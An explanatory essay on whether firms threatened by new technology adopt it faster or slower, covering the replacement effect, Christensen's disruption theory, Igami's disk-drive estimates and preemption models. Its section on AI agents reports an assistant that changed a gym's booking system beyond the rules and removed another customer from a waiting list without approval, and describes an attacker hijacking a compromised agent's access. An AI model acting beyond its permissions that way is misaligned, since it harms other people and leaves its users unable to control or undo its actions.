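# Do incumbents facing disruption adopt the threatening technology faster or slower?

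## What the question asks

Economists and management scholars have studied for decades how established firms respond when a new technology threatens their main business. They still disagree about whether the threat slows or speeds up a firm's adoption of the technology.

Two familiar cases show why the question is hard to settle. Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, passed up a chance to buy Netflix for $50 million around 2000 (Fortune, 2024). It opened its own online DVD rental service only in August 2004, six years after Netflix's website went live, and was bankrupt by 2010. Newspapers moved much sooner. In *Newspapers Online*, a 1996 column for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, Outing counted 1,115 online newspaper services worldwide, up from about 100 at the start of 1995, and 368 American dailies already had one. Yet newspapers lost most of their advertising income over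 the next two decades.

Speed may matter less than the Blockbuster story suggests, or newspapers may have been quick in one respect and slow in more important ones. Choosing between these readings requires defining "fast" and a few other terms.

An *incumbent* is a firm already earning profits from the existing way of doing something, such as Blockbuster with its shops in 1998. An *entrant* has no such business and starts with the new technology, as Netflix did that year. The labels depend on the technology. Netflix was the entrant in DVD rental by post, but it was an incumbent when streaming arrived because it had a DVD business to lose. *Cannibalization* happens when sales of a firm's new product replace sales of its old one, for example when a Blockbuster customer subscribes to the company's online service and stops visiting its shop.

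*Disruption* here means any new technology that threatens an incumbent's main source of profit, as online listings threatened newspapers' classified advertising. This is broader than the definition used by Clayton Christensen, the Harvard business scholar who popularized the word, for whom disruption happens when smaller firms with fewer resources successfully challenge established ones. *Disruptive firms* (2017), a working paper from the research group CocciaLAB, instead defines disruptors as market leaders that deliberately introduce new generations of durable goods and so destroy the market for similar older ones. Both definitions specify in advance who introduces the new technology, which is awkward when the question is whether incumbents do.

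### Four meanings of "faster"

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that researchers often use "adopting", "using", "investing in" and "innovating with" AI interchangeably, and rarely state which one they measured. The debate about incumbents is similarly unclear, because "adopting faster" can refer to the date of first use, the amount spent, how far the firm reorganizes its work, or how carefully it checks the technology.

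The date of adoption depends heavily on what counts as use. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services; it then began asking about use in any business function, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Castellacci cites a comparison in which the narrower question yields 7 percent of American firms and the wider one 17 percent. A researcher who missed the change of wording would see a burst of adoption that never happened. The date also depends on whether one counts first use by the firm or by its workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function. Workers used it for their own tasks at 23 percent of firms, sometimes where the firm itself had not adopted AI.

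Whether an adoption date counts as late also depends on what it is compared with. Blockbuster's DVD subscription service was six years behind Netflix, but it was less obviously late relative to the market. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Blockbuster launches DVD subscription service* puts online subscriptions at $289 million in the year before the launch, about 3.5 percent of an $8.2 billion American film rental business.

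A firm can adopt a technology early without spending much on it, for example by opening a website with two people and a rented server. Comparisons of spending between incumbents and entrants are also easily misleading. An entrant puts nearly all its money into the new technology because it has nothing else to spend on, so almost any incumbent looks slow when spending is measured as a share of budget. In dollars, a large incumbent may outspend every entrant.

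Reorganization is harder to observe, and it is the step on which early adopters are most often late. A daily newspaper that opened a website in 1995 would be among the first adopters by date. But if in 2005 its reporters still wrote to the print deadline, an editor copied the finished stories to the site at night, and the print sales team gave away web ads with print ones, it would be later to reorganize than a rival that launched a site in 1999 with separate staff, deadlines and prices.

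The example is invented, but it resembles what happened. Mensing (2007), in *Online Revenue Business Model Has Changed Little Since 1996*, found that American newspapers overall had not significantly altered their online strategies between 1996 and 2005, despite fierce competition for advertising. The finding concerns how newspapers tried to make money online, so it is weaker evidence about how newsrooms worked. *Responding to Complementary-Asset Discontinuities*, a study of six newspapers from 1995 to 2019, also separates the levels at which a firm can adapt. A newspaper can change its resources by acquiring new means of distribution and still have to adapt to altered demand and new surrounding businesses. At the level of resources, the six newspapers adopted the new assets according to how well these seemed to fit their existing skills.

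Firms' use of AI today shows a similar gap between adopting a technology and reorganizing around it. Among American firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent use it only to help people with tasks, not to replace or create tasks. Only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Employment is a rough proxy, since a firm can reorganize thoroughly without cutting jobs, but these figures suggest that most firms using AI have not reorganized around it.

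Care, the last of the four, is an inverse measure of speed, because a firm that skips its tests reaches first use sooner. An early date may therefore reflect either skill or neglect. A late firm can also be careful, as Blockbuster was when it studied another online rental service for a year and then tested online ordering on employees and consumers before its launch.

### Selling the technology and using it

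A firm can sell a new technology as a product or use it to do its own work. A newspaper's website was a new product for readers, while page-layout software changed how the paper made the product it already sold. Castellacci applies this distinction to AI by classifying each system from the point of view of the organization that holds it, so the same system can be an innovation for its developer and an adoption for its buyer.

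In one of Castellacci's cases, one company has a new product to sell and another uses it to do an old job in a new way. In 2025 the consulting firm KPMG took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells alongside its business software, and applied it to some two hundred thousand pages of KPMG's own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. KPMG's competitors could buy the same assistant but not the archive.

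The distinction matters because selling a technology and using it internally threaten existing profit in different ways. A firm that sells a new product may cannibalize its old one as its own customers switch. A firm that uses the technology internally usually just saves money, but if it charges for its staff's time, it may no longer be able to bill for the time it saves. Software outsourcing companies, which write and maintain other firms' software, face both risks. They can sell clients AI agents that answer support requests, and they can also use agents to do coding that their own engineers used to do.

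### AI agents and oversight

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions itself. For example, a system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, issues the refund and writes to the customer is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts a reply is not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act on connected systems. The report came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials, and its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev.

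Castellacci regards agency as a way of deploying AI, not a separate technology. If that is right, a company can turn an assistant it already has into an agent by giving it permissions, such as a login to the payments system or the right to edit customer records. The company need not buy anything, and its answer to a survey question about using AI stays the same. The date a firm first used AI is therefore a poor guide to when it began letting AI act, or how much it lets AI do.

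*Oversight* means the checks on an agent: testing before use, limits on what it may do, human review, monitoring, and the ability to stop it and undo its actions. The fullest official account is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend testing an agent in a sealed-off environment before connecting it to live systems, and granting it no more access than its task requires. They want a person to approve certain decisions and to be able to watch the agent while it works, interrupt it, and reverse what it did. They advise organizations to use agents only on low-risk tasks for now.

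A company's oversight is weak when an agent can spend money, change records or publish with no prior test, limit or reviewer. What the agent can do matters as much as the missing checks, so an agent that can only sort one employee's meeting notes may need no reviewer.

The agencies give an invented case that comes close to the full description. A company has an agent handle purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The fraud takes longer to discover because the logs show a trusted agent at work. This company was a fast adopter by date of first use, and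 perhaps also by depth of reorganization.

A much smaller but real incident came to light in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo this. The assistant was working for a customer, not the gym, so the incident is poor evidence of how companies run their own agents, but it does show that an agent can change records without approval and be unable to reverse the change.

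*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight can be expensive enough to undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works on its own. Agents may also act too quickly for a person to follow, and some of their actions are irreversible. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to cut back on oversight. But the Singapore meeting identified doubts about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to adoption, so a firm that tests well might deploy more agents, and sooner. The cyber-security agencies also recommend starting an agent with narrow permissions and widening them with experience, which would let a firm adopt early without being careless. Whether threatened firms actually behave this way is an empirical question, and knowing how early they adopt doesn't answer it.

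### The three positions

The first view is that incumbents adopt more slowly, because part of what they would earn from the new technology replaces profit they already have, while an entrant's gain is all new. The second is that they adopt faster, because they have the most to lose and may want to adopt early enough to keep a rival out. The third is that managers wait until the losses are plain, then spend heavily and quickly without changing much about how the work is done.

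The first two are less opposed than they sound. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of methods for studying competition over time, summarizes the economist Mitsuru Igami's work on makers of hard disk drives during the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Entrants were substantially more likely than incumbents to make the new format. Igami's model includes cannibalization, which discourages incumbents from switching, and the wish to deter entrants, which encourages them to switch and may partly offset cannibalization. The cost of switching could favor either side, because an incumbent can share expenses between old and new products but may also find its old habits hard to give up. Someone who thinks incumbents are slow can accept all these forces and dispute only their relative size, which may well differ by industry.

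The third view is mostly about spending, reorganization, and what happens after a late start. None of the three views, as scholars usually put them, covers how carefully a firm checks the technology it has adopted.

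## The case that incumbents adopt more slowly

Scholars who expect incumbents to adopt slowly disagree about whether this is a mistake. Economists usually see it as sensible, while management scholars usually see it as a mistake that capable firms make by following ordinary good practice. This matters for prediction, since a firm that waits because it is profitable should adopt quickly once waiting stops being profitable, while a firm that waits out of habit may keep waiting.

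### Profit that replaces profit

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that incumbents can have good reason to wait. Jean Tirole later called this the *replacement effect*, because part of what an incumbent earns from the new technology only replaces profit it already had. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, presents the argument as little more than common sense, since a firm that does well under the status quo is unlikely to develop the technology that disrupts it.

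Suppose that over the life of a technology an incumbent would earn 100 by keeping to the old way of working and 130 by switching, and that switching costs 40. It would gain only 30, which is less than the cost, so it does not switch. A firm with no old business might earn only 60 from the new technology, since it starts without customers or a brand. But it has no existing earnings to give up, so the whole 60 is gain, and it comes out 20 ahead after paying the same 40.

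Write O for the incumbent's profit with the old technology, N for its profit with the new one, E for the entrant's profit, and K for the cost of adopting. The incumbent adopts only if N − O > K, and the entrant only if E > K. So the entrant goes ahead while the incumbent holds back whenever

N − O < K < E

which here is 30 < 40 < 60. The incumbent would make more than twice as much out of the technology as the entrant does, and it still declines.

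This explains why an incumbent might refuse to adopt. If the cost of adoption falls over time, as it usually does, the incumbent may instead adopt late. Suppose the cost starts at 70 and drops by 10 a year, and each firm adopts as soon as its gain exceeds the cost. The entrant then adopts after two years, when the cost is 50, and the incumbent after five, when it is 20. The incumbent is three years later than the entrant even though neither firm is lazy or badly informed.

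Arrow analyzed an invention that makes an existing product cheaper to produce, and the strength of his argument depends partly on the details. Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and buyers would take 100 units if it were free and one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price. A monopolist does best by selling 20 units at $80, for a profit of $400. In a competitive industry, the price falls to $60 and nobody earns a profit. If someone then finds a way to make the product for $10, the monopolist's best profit rises to $2,025, a gain of $1,625. An outside inventor who licenses the method to the competitive firms can collect the full $2,025 in royalties. The outside inventor's reward is larger by $400, the monopolist's old profit.

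If the invention cuts the cost by only a dollar, the outside inventor collects $40 and the monopolist gains about $20. Existing profit therefore halves the reward for a minor improvement but reduces the reward for a dramatic one by only a fifth. This makes it hard to explain large upheavals by the replacement effect alone. When the new technology is far better and the incumbent can still charge well for it, the incumbent's incentive to adopt is large and only somewhat smaller than an outsider's. The effect is much stronger when the new technology is good for customers but earns less per sale than the old one. N may then be lower than O, and a secure incumbent would refuse the technology even if adopting it were free.

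The argument depends largely on the incumbent's existing profit being secure. Shapiro attributes the muted incentive to a firm that will make substantial sales whether or not it innovates, such as Arrow's monopolist, who faces no threat. In the worked case, the incumbent can count on its 100 only if nobody else adopts. Once a rival can take that profit, the incumbent may have reason to adopt early to keep the rival out, which is preemption. The replacement effect is therefore strongest while managers believe the old business is safe, even if they are wrong.

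Shapiro also points out that a large firm can apply a cheaper process to more output, so a technology that saves a dollar per unit is worth more to it than to a small rival that cannot grow. Incumbents therefore have less reason to delay adopting a tool that cuts their internal costs than to delay adopting a product that competes with their own.

### Customers who do not want it yet

Christensen's explanation starts with managers who believe the old business is safe because their customers keep telling them so. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he used a database of every hard disk drive introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994 to see which firms led and which lagged at each change of technology. He first hypothesized that change in this industry was too fast and too difficult for established firms to keep up with, but he rejected this based on the data.

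Established firms had led every change that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted, such as capacity. Christensen calls these changes *sustaining*. Some were very hard to make. The pioneers of disks coated with a thin metal film, among them IBM and Control Data, each spent more than eight years and $50 million on the work. IBM and its rivals then each spent more than $100 million on a new kind of read-write head. About sixty firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986. Only four tried to use the new heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

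The changes that displaced the leading firms were technically easier. Engineers could build a smaller drive from off-the-shelf components, often in a simpler arrangement than before, but the leading firms' customers had no use for it. Christensen compares a typical 5.25-inch drive in 1981, when that size was less than a year old, with the 8-inch drive that minicomputer makers were then buying.

| 1981 | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
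|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Price of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Judging by this table, the new drive would have had little appeal for minicomputer makers, since it had a sixth of the capacity and cost four times as much per megabyte. But it was small, light and cheap enough to use in desktop computers, which were only just emerging as a business.

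In Christensen's account, incumbents adopt late because of how they allocate money. To get engineers and a budget, a project's backers must forecast sales, and those forecasts rely on what the firm's best customers want. For makers of 8-inch disk drives, these were minicomputer makers, who wanted more capacity in the same size. Managers therefore declined to fund smaller drives year after year, each time for a defensible reason. Entrants meanwhile sold small drives to desktop makers and improved them until they were good enough for minicomputers. By the time the incumbents' customers asked for small drives, the entrants had years of experience making them. Christensen's later book with Michael Raynor, *The Innovator's Solution*, adds a second route, in which the entrant starts with the incumbent's least profitable customers and the incumbent gladly lets them go.

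Arrow and Christensen would both expect the incumbent to adopt late, but for different reasons. Arrow's manager knows that switching would yield 130 and correctly concludes that an extra 30 isn't worth 40. Christensen's manager relies on customers who don't want the product, so the manager might forecast only 105 and rejects the project based on a wrong forecast.

Their accounts also imply different remedies. Christensen recommends that incumbents set up a semi-autonomous unit to sell the new product and listen to its own customers. If the problem is a bad forecast, that could help a great deal. If the problem is replacement, the unit will adopt sooner only because it ignores the damage to its parent. In the worked case, the owners of both would be 10 worse off than if they had done nothing.

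### Knowledge, beliefs and careers

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990 that incumbents can be slow because of how they organize their knowledge, a reason that has little to do with profits or customers. They studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, an industry in which the leading firm repeatedly lost its place when a new generation of machines arrived. They distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together. A firm tends to organize its teams around the current design, with one group for each major part and settled habits about what the groups tell each other. When a new product rearranges familiar parts, each group recognizes its own part and misses the change in how the parts interact. Engineers at Kasper Instruments, a leading maker, examined a new machine from Canon and dismissed it as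 a copy of their own.

A firm with this problem may adopt on time but do it badly. Small disk drives seem a likely example, since they combined familiar components in a new arrangement. If Henderson and Clark's explanation fits that industry, it should have cost established drive makers more than newcomers to bring out the smaller drives.

Polaroid invested early in digital imaging but was slow to sell a digital camera. It set up an electronic imaging group in 1981, was spending about 42 percent of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989, and had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera in 1992. It did not launch the camera until 1996, by which time it had many competitors. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti (2000) trace the delay to senior executives' beliefs. Polaroid sold instant cameras cheaply and made its money on the film, and its executives were convinced that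 a photography company earns its living from film and that customers would always want a physical print. These executives were willing to fund research but reluctant to sell a product that used no film.

One can read the same facts as an example of the replacement effect. Polaroid's executives were right that the profit was in film, and a digital camera would have replaced film sales with something less profitable. Kodak's experience suggests that the new business really was worth little. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, recounts that Christensen worked with Kodak on its response to digital photography and praised its execution. Kodak was for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28 percent of the market, and still went bankrupt. Without film to sell, digital photography was a small business with narrow margins. Fujifilm, Kodak's rival, applied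 its skill in chemistry to other products, including coatings for flat-panel displays, and digital cameras came to make up about 5 percent of a $21 billion company. Polaroid and Kodak moved at different speeds but met much the same end, so the belief that delayed Polaroid's launch may have hurt the company less than it seems.

The conflict of interest can also lie with the manager who has to approve the purchase, rather than with the firm. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager’s AI Dilemma*, Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang argued in a February 2026 working paper that some tools improve a company's results while eroding that manager's authority. The manager's work may shrink from deciding to monitoring, decisions may move to an analytics team or an algorithm, or the manager may be left with fewer people and a smaller budget. In a hypothetical example, a purchasing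 manager might stall an AI tool that clearly cuts costs because it centralizes the decisions that gave the manager influence.

The replacement effect also applies to managers' careers. The company collects the gain from a project while the manager bears the loss, so the manager may refuse it even when N − O comfortably exceeds K. Entrants largely escape this problem because few people in a new company have an established role to protect. The effect should matter most for tools that department heads buy on their own authority, and less when a frightened chief executive decides.

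Narayandas and Zhang also describe "symbolic adoption", in which a team praises the new tool but carries on as before. They suggest changing the manager's job along with the technology, for example by rebuilding it around harder judgments, keeping a right to override the system, and making believable promises about what the manager will do next. They think these changes belong together. The right to override an AI system doesn't make up for losing all the interesting work.

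### Measuring the delay in disk drives

All of these explanations predict that incumbents adopt late, so counting late incumbents cannot distinguish between them. The most careful attempt to separate the causes is Igami's study of disk drives, the industry Christensen studied. Igami set out the method in a draft, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2013), and published a revised version in the *Journal of Political Economy* (2017).

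Igami compiled the data by hand from the *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual trade directory that recorded the activities of every drive maker in the world. The full set covers 178 firms and 1,378 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year). As the industry moved from one disk size to the next, only about half of the major incumbents ever made the next generation of drive, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

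The "half" figure needs care because Igami counts a firm as an entrant only if it first appeared as a maker of the new drive, so every entrant adopted by definition. The comparison omits companies that considered entering and decided against it. The two-year lag is a fairer measure, and the statistical model deals with the problem by also including firms that announced a drive but never shipped one.

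Igami's detailed analysis covers the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, using 259 firm-years of data. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed for the same buyers. Each year in the model, an incumbent that makes only the old drive can leave the industry and sell its assets, continue making only the old drive, or pay a one-time cost to make both drives from the following year. A potential entrant can pay its own one-time cost to enter or give up.

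The incumbent's choice is a fuller version of the inequality above. Leaving aside the option of quitting, it adopts when

β × (V_both − V_old) > K

where V_both is the value, from next year onward, of a firm that makes both drives, V_old is the value of a firm that makes only the old one, and β, set at 0.88, discounts the future. K also includes a random element that differs by firm and year, which is why similar firms adopt at different times. Cannibalization makes V_both − V_old smaller, and preemption enters because both values depend on how many rivals have already moved.

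Igami first used sales and price data to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. From these estimates, and the assumption that firms choose their output to maximize profit, Igami inferred production costs and then calculated the profit each type of firm would earn against any number of competitors. To estimate K, the remaining unknown, Igami solved the model backward from 1998 and looked for the adoption costs that made the observed adoptions, entries and exits most likely. If incumbents had often passed up adoption when it would have been very profitable, the method would have assigned them a high cost.

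Igami estimated that adopting the new drives cost incumbents 1.99 and entrants 4.60, in the model's units. Igami assumed that both costs fell by about 6 percent a year, in line with the cost of making the drives.

Igami then ran the model again with one force removed at a time. Removing cannibalization meant splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one that kept making old drives and one that could make new ones without regard to the other's sales. Removing preemption meant having firms treat the number of rivals as something they could not influence. Removing the difference in costs meant giving both types of firm the average, 3.30. For each run, Igami measured the gap between the shares of entrants and incumbents that had adopted by a given year, averaged over the first half of the period.

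| Version of the model | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three forces present | 10.32 |
| Without cannibalization | 5.27 |
| Without preemption | 16.45 |
| Without the cost difference | 51.73 |

Removing cannibalization closes about half of the gap. Igami's draft estimates that cannibalization can explain at least 51 percent of it, and the published version at least 57 percent. The other two forces helped the incumbents. They would have adopted even later without preemption. Without their cost advantage, hardly any would have adopted, and the model never has more than two incumbents making the new drive.

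Incumbents' readiness to adopt also varied over time. In the estimated model, an incumbent's chance of adopting in a given year rises to 37 percent around 1988, just before demand for the small drives took off, and then falls to 1 percent. By then a dozen firms were making them, and a latecomer had little to gain. Much of what looks like late adoption in this industry came from firms that missed one good opportunity and then decided never to adopt.

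Igami concludes that cannibalization could explain much of what scholars had attributed to organizational inertia. Old habits, muddled knowledge and stubborn executives should make adopting costly, but the incumbents' cost was less than half of the entrants'. This counts against Henderson and Clark's explanation in an industry where one might expect it to fit.

Igami cautions that the 4.60 covers both the cost of entering the disk drive business and the cost of developing the new drive. An entrant that later gives up can recover a sell-off value, which Igami estimates at 4.00. On one reading, then, only about 0.60 of the entrant's cost is the cost of innovating, well under the incumbent's 1.99. Incumbents would then have been worse at the new technology itself and ahead overall only because they already had factories, staff and buyers. The estimates come without standard errors, so it is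 hard to tell how precise they are. The result rules out the claim that inertia left incumbents at an overall disadvantage, but some inertia could still have existed and been outweighed by the benefits of experience.

Two features of Igami's study also favor Arrow over Christensen. First, Igami's model assumes that firms foresee demand correctly, whereas Christensen's firms misjudge it because they listen to the wrong customers. In the model, misjudgment would have to appear as an unusually high cost of adopting. The estimates show no such cost, but this is indirect evidence about what managers believed. Second, Christensen's explanation fits best where the new product first sells to different customers, as the 5.25-inch drive did in 1981. Igami studied a transition between two drives with the same customers, where cannibalization should be strongest, so the 57 percent would probably be lower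 for other transitions.

Some evidence suggests that the same forces operate outside high technology. Igami and Nathan Yang studied where hamburger chains opened outlets in Canada between 1970 and 2005. They found that the tradeoff between taking sales from a chain's own outlets and keeping rivals out was an important influence on how the market developed. Opening another outlet is not the same as adopting a new technology, but it involves a similar tradeoff.

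### Testing Christensen's theory on its own cases

Critics have challenged Christensen's explanation more than Arrow's, partly because he claims that incumbents are slow and also that they usually fail as a result. Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian, re-examined his case studies in the *New Yorker* in 2014 and, according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*, found them weak in several ways. One of her examples was Seagate, a maker of 5.25-inch drives that Christensen's book presents as a victim of the 3.5-inch drive. Seagate lost its lead for a time but recovered, and Christensen's first chapter lists it with IBM and Quantum as a leader in the next generation of read-write heads. Lepore also suspected that the theory owed its popularity more to anxiety about financial collapse than to evidence.

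The first chapter also shows that most new firms failed, which complicates this case. Of the seventeen firms in the disk drive industry in 1976, all but IBM's drive business (94 percent) had failed or been acquired by 1995. But 129 firms entered during the same period, and 109 of them (84 percent) failed too. The true difference may be smaller, because the older firms had more years in which to fail and their figure includes acquisitions.

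Christensen rejected Lepore's criticism angrily, though he agreed that people used the word "disruption" too loosely. His usual answer to statistical tests was that their measures were too blunt and that only detailed case histories could show the theory at work. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested it that way. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), they took all 77 examples of disruption from Christensen's first two books and interviewed about eighty experts on those industries. More than half were academics, and the rest were writers of industry histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the business. The interviewers did not mention disruption until the end of each interview.

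King and Baatartogtokh broke Christensen's theory into four elements and asked experts on each case about them. The first was whether the leading firms were improving their products before the new technology arrived. The second was whether those improvements had gone beyond what most customers could use, which Christensen calls overshoot. The third was whether the leaders could legally have made a simpler, cheaper product and still profited from it. The fourth was whether they floundered, meaning lost significant market share. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer in Christensen's favor.

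| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | 24 |
| Improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 60 |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 30 |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 29 |
| All four | 7 | 70 |

Seven cases, 9 percent of the total, meet every criterion. They include Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. The share is low mainly because only 17 cases show overshoot, so no more than 17 could have qualified.

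In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, on Digitopoly, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans treats overshoot as secondary, since a firm can serve its present customers well and still be disrupted. He would also drop the 24 of 77 cases in which incumbents were not improving, because Christensen's theory is about well-managed firms and these cases do not test it. He would then ask how many of the remaining 53 ended in real failure, by a stricter standard than floundering. Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot is the logical basis for Christensen's claim that incumbents neglect part of the market, and that Christensen and Raynor had chosen all 77 cases themselves, so the sample already favored them.

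The published totals cannot settle the argument. Incumbents were improving in 53 cases and floundering in 48, so both were true in between 24 and 48 cases. By Gans's test, the theory therefore holds in 45 to 91 percent of the relevant cases, before any tightening of the definition of failure. If the incumbent must also have been able to respond, which Gans considers the heart of the theory, the number of cases could be anywhere from 7 to 47. King and Baatartogtokh have shown that the full theory rarely applies, but how often the shorter version applies is still an open question.

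Other defenders criticized the method. In Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objects that the theory has more than four elements, that over forty earlier articles had tested or challenged it, and that 79 experts are too few to judge 77 industries. The last objection is fair for any single case, since the verdict may rest on one person's memory. It matters less for the totals, unless the experts were consistently biased in one direction.

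A more basic limitation is that none of the four questions covers when the incumbent adopted the new technology. A firm can flounder after adopting early, as Kodak did. The interviews still help explain slow adoption, because the experts gave reasons for it that neither Christensen nor Arrow had in mind.

In 30 of the cases, incumbents could not have responded. Accreditation rules limited how much teaching American law schools could put online, and until 1978 regulation kept American airlines from competing on price. Nobody thought that sawmill companies had the skills to compete with plastics makers. These firms adopted late or not at all because they had no real choice, and changing how they set budgets would not have helped.

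King and Baatartogtokh suspect that in at least 30 percent of the cases, entrants beat incumbents simply because there were more of them. When a new opportunity opens up, as with roadside restaurants after the Second World War or online shops in the 1990s, far more newcomers than established firms pursue it. If ten incumbents and ninety entrants all try with equal speed and skill, an entrant will be first nine times in ten. An observer who looks only at who won would wrongly conclude that incumbents are slow. Igami avoids this problem by comparing the share of incumbents that had adopted with the share of entrants that had.

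Some incumbents were also right to wait. In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that drive makers were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive just as they had ignored earlier sizes. Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print, and they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. The larger sizes came to dominate, and manufacturers eventually stopped making 1.8-inch drives. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace other forms of medical imaging, but it settled into specialized uses such as prenatal care. A hospital that held back from replacing its X-ray machines would have seemed slow in 2003, but ten years later its decision would have looked sensible.

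Scholars still have not agreed on what the theory of disruptive innovation covers. Konno (2026) reviewed 149 documents on it, listed the unresolved issues, and proposed another definition. A theory with so many versions is hard to refute, which helps explain why its defenders and critics can both find support in the same 77 cases.

King and Baatartogtokh's expert on small disk drives, who directs a research program on corporate strategy, offered an explanation closer to Arrow's. In his research, firms with the skills to compete in the new market tended to adopt, while weaker firms took what profit they could from the old market as it declined. He thought managers chose correctly on average. This would explain why half of drive makers never moved to a new size. But Igami's model treats incumbents as identical apart from random differences in cost, so it cannot show whether the weaker firms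 were the ones that stayed behind.

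## The case that a threat makes incumbents adopt faster

Arrow assumed that a monopolist could count on its old profit whether or not it adopted a new technology. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in a 1982 article on why monopolies last. In their model, the monopolist knows that if it does not adopt the technology, a rival will. It therefore compares its profit from adopting with what it would earn competing against that rival, which is much less than it earns today.

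### More to lose than the entrant can win

In the worked case, a secure incumbent declines to pay 40 for a technology that would raise its profit only from 100 to 130. Now suppose an entrant is ready to come in, only one firm can have the technology, and the incumbent would earn 45 if left with the old one. Getting the technology is now worth 85 to the incumbent, the difference between 130 and 45. That is more than the cost and more than the 60 the entrant would earn, so the incumbent would outbid the entrant.

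Write D for the incumbent's profit when the entrant has the new technology and the incumbent does not. The incumbent outbids the entrant whenever

N − D > E, which is the same as N > D + E

In other words, a monopolist must earn more than two competing firms would earn together, here 130 against 105. This is usually true, because competition lowers prices and so passes some of the profit to customers. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, uses Tirole's term for the difference, the *efficiency effect*. The profit of 100 that held back Arrow's monopolist is not part of the condition, because the incumbent will stop earning it whichever firm gets the technology.

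The threat also changes when the incumbent adopts. In the version where the cost falls each year, the entrant adopts after two years, so an incumbent that wants to keep it out must adopt after one, at a cost of 60. That leaves the incumbent with 70, which is 25 more than if it let the entrant in but 30 less than it earned without the threat. Preemption can therefore look like a mistake in the company's accounts. Nault and Vandenbosch (2000) describe an incumbent that may lose money at the margin on the new technology to protect its leading position.

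However, Gilbert and Newbery pointed out that a monopolist may patent an invention only to keep it from others, and then leave it unused. A researcher who measures adoption by counting patents or purchases would mistake that firm for an early adopter.

### Whether adopting keeps the entrant out

The assumptions Gilbert lists for this result include that the firm that spends the most is almost certain to get the technology, and that its patent closes off every other way into the market. Many threatening technologies do not meet these conditions. For example, a newspaper that opened a website in 1995 did not prevent others from opening sites for classified advertisements.

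Suppose the entrant comes in whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent would earn 55 if it also had the new technology and 45 if it did not. Adopting would then gain it only 10, far below the cost.

| The incumbent's situation | Profit if it adopts | Profit if it does not | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant threatens it | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Adopting keeps the entrant out | 130 | 45 | 85 |
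| The entrant comes in anyway | 55 | 45 | 10 |

The same threat can nearly triple the incentive to adopt or cut it by two-thirds. Most real cases lie in between. If adopting keeps the entrant out with probability p, the gain is

130p + 55(1 − p) − 45 = 10 + 75p

The threat makes adoption more attractive than it is for a secure incumbent only if p is above about 27 percent, and it makes adoption worth the cost of 40 only if p is above 40 percent. An incumbent that sees no chance of stopping the entrant would adopt later than a secure one. In the version where the cost falls each year, it would adopt after seven years instead of five. It would do better to profit from the old business while it lasts.

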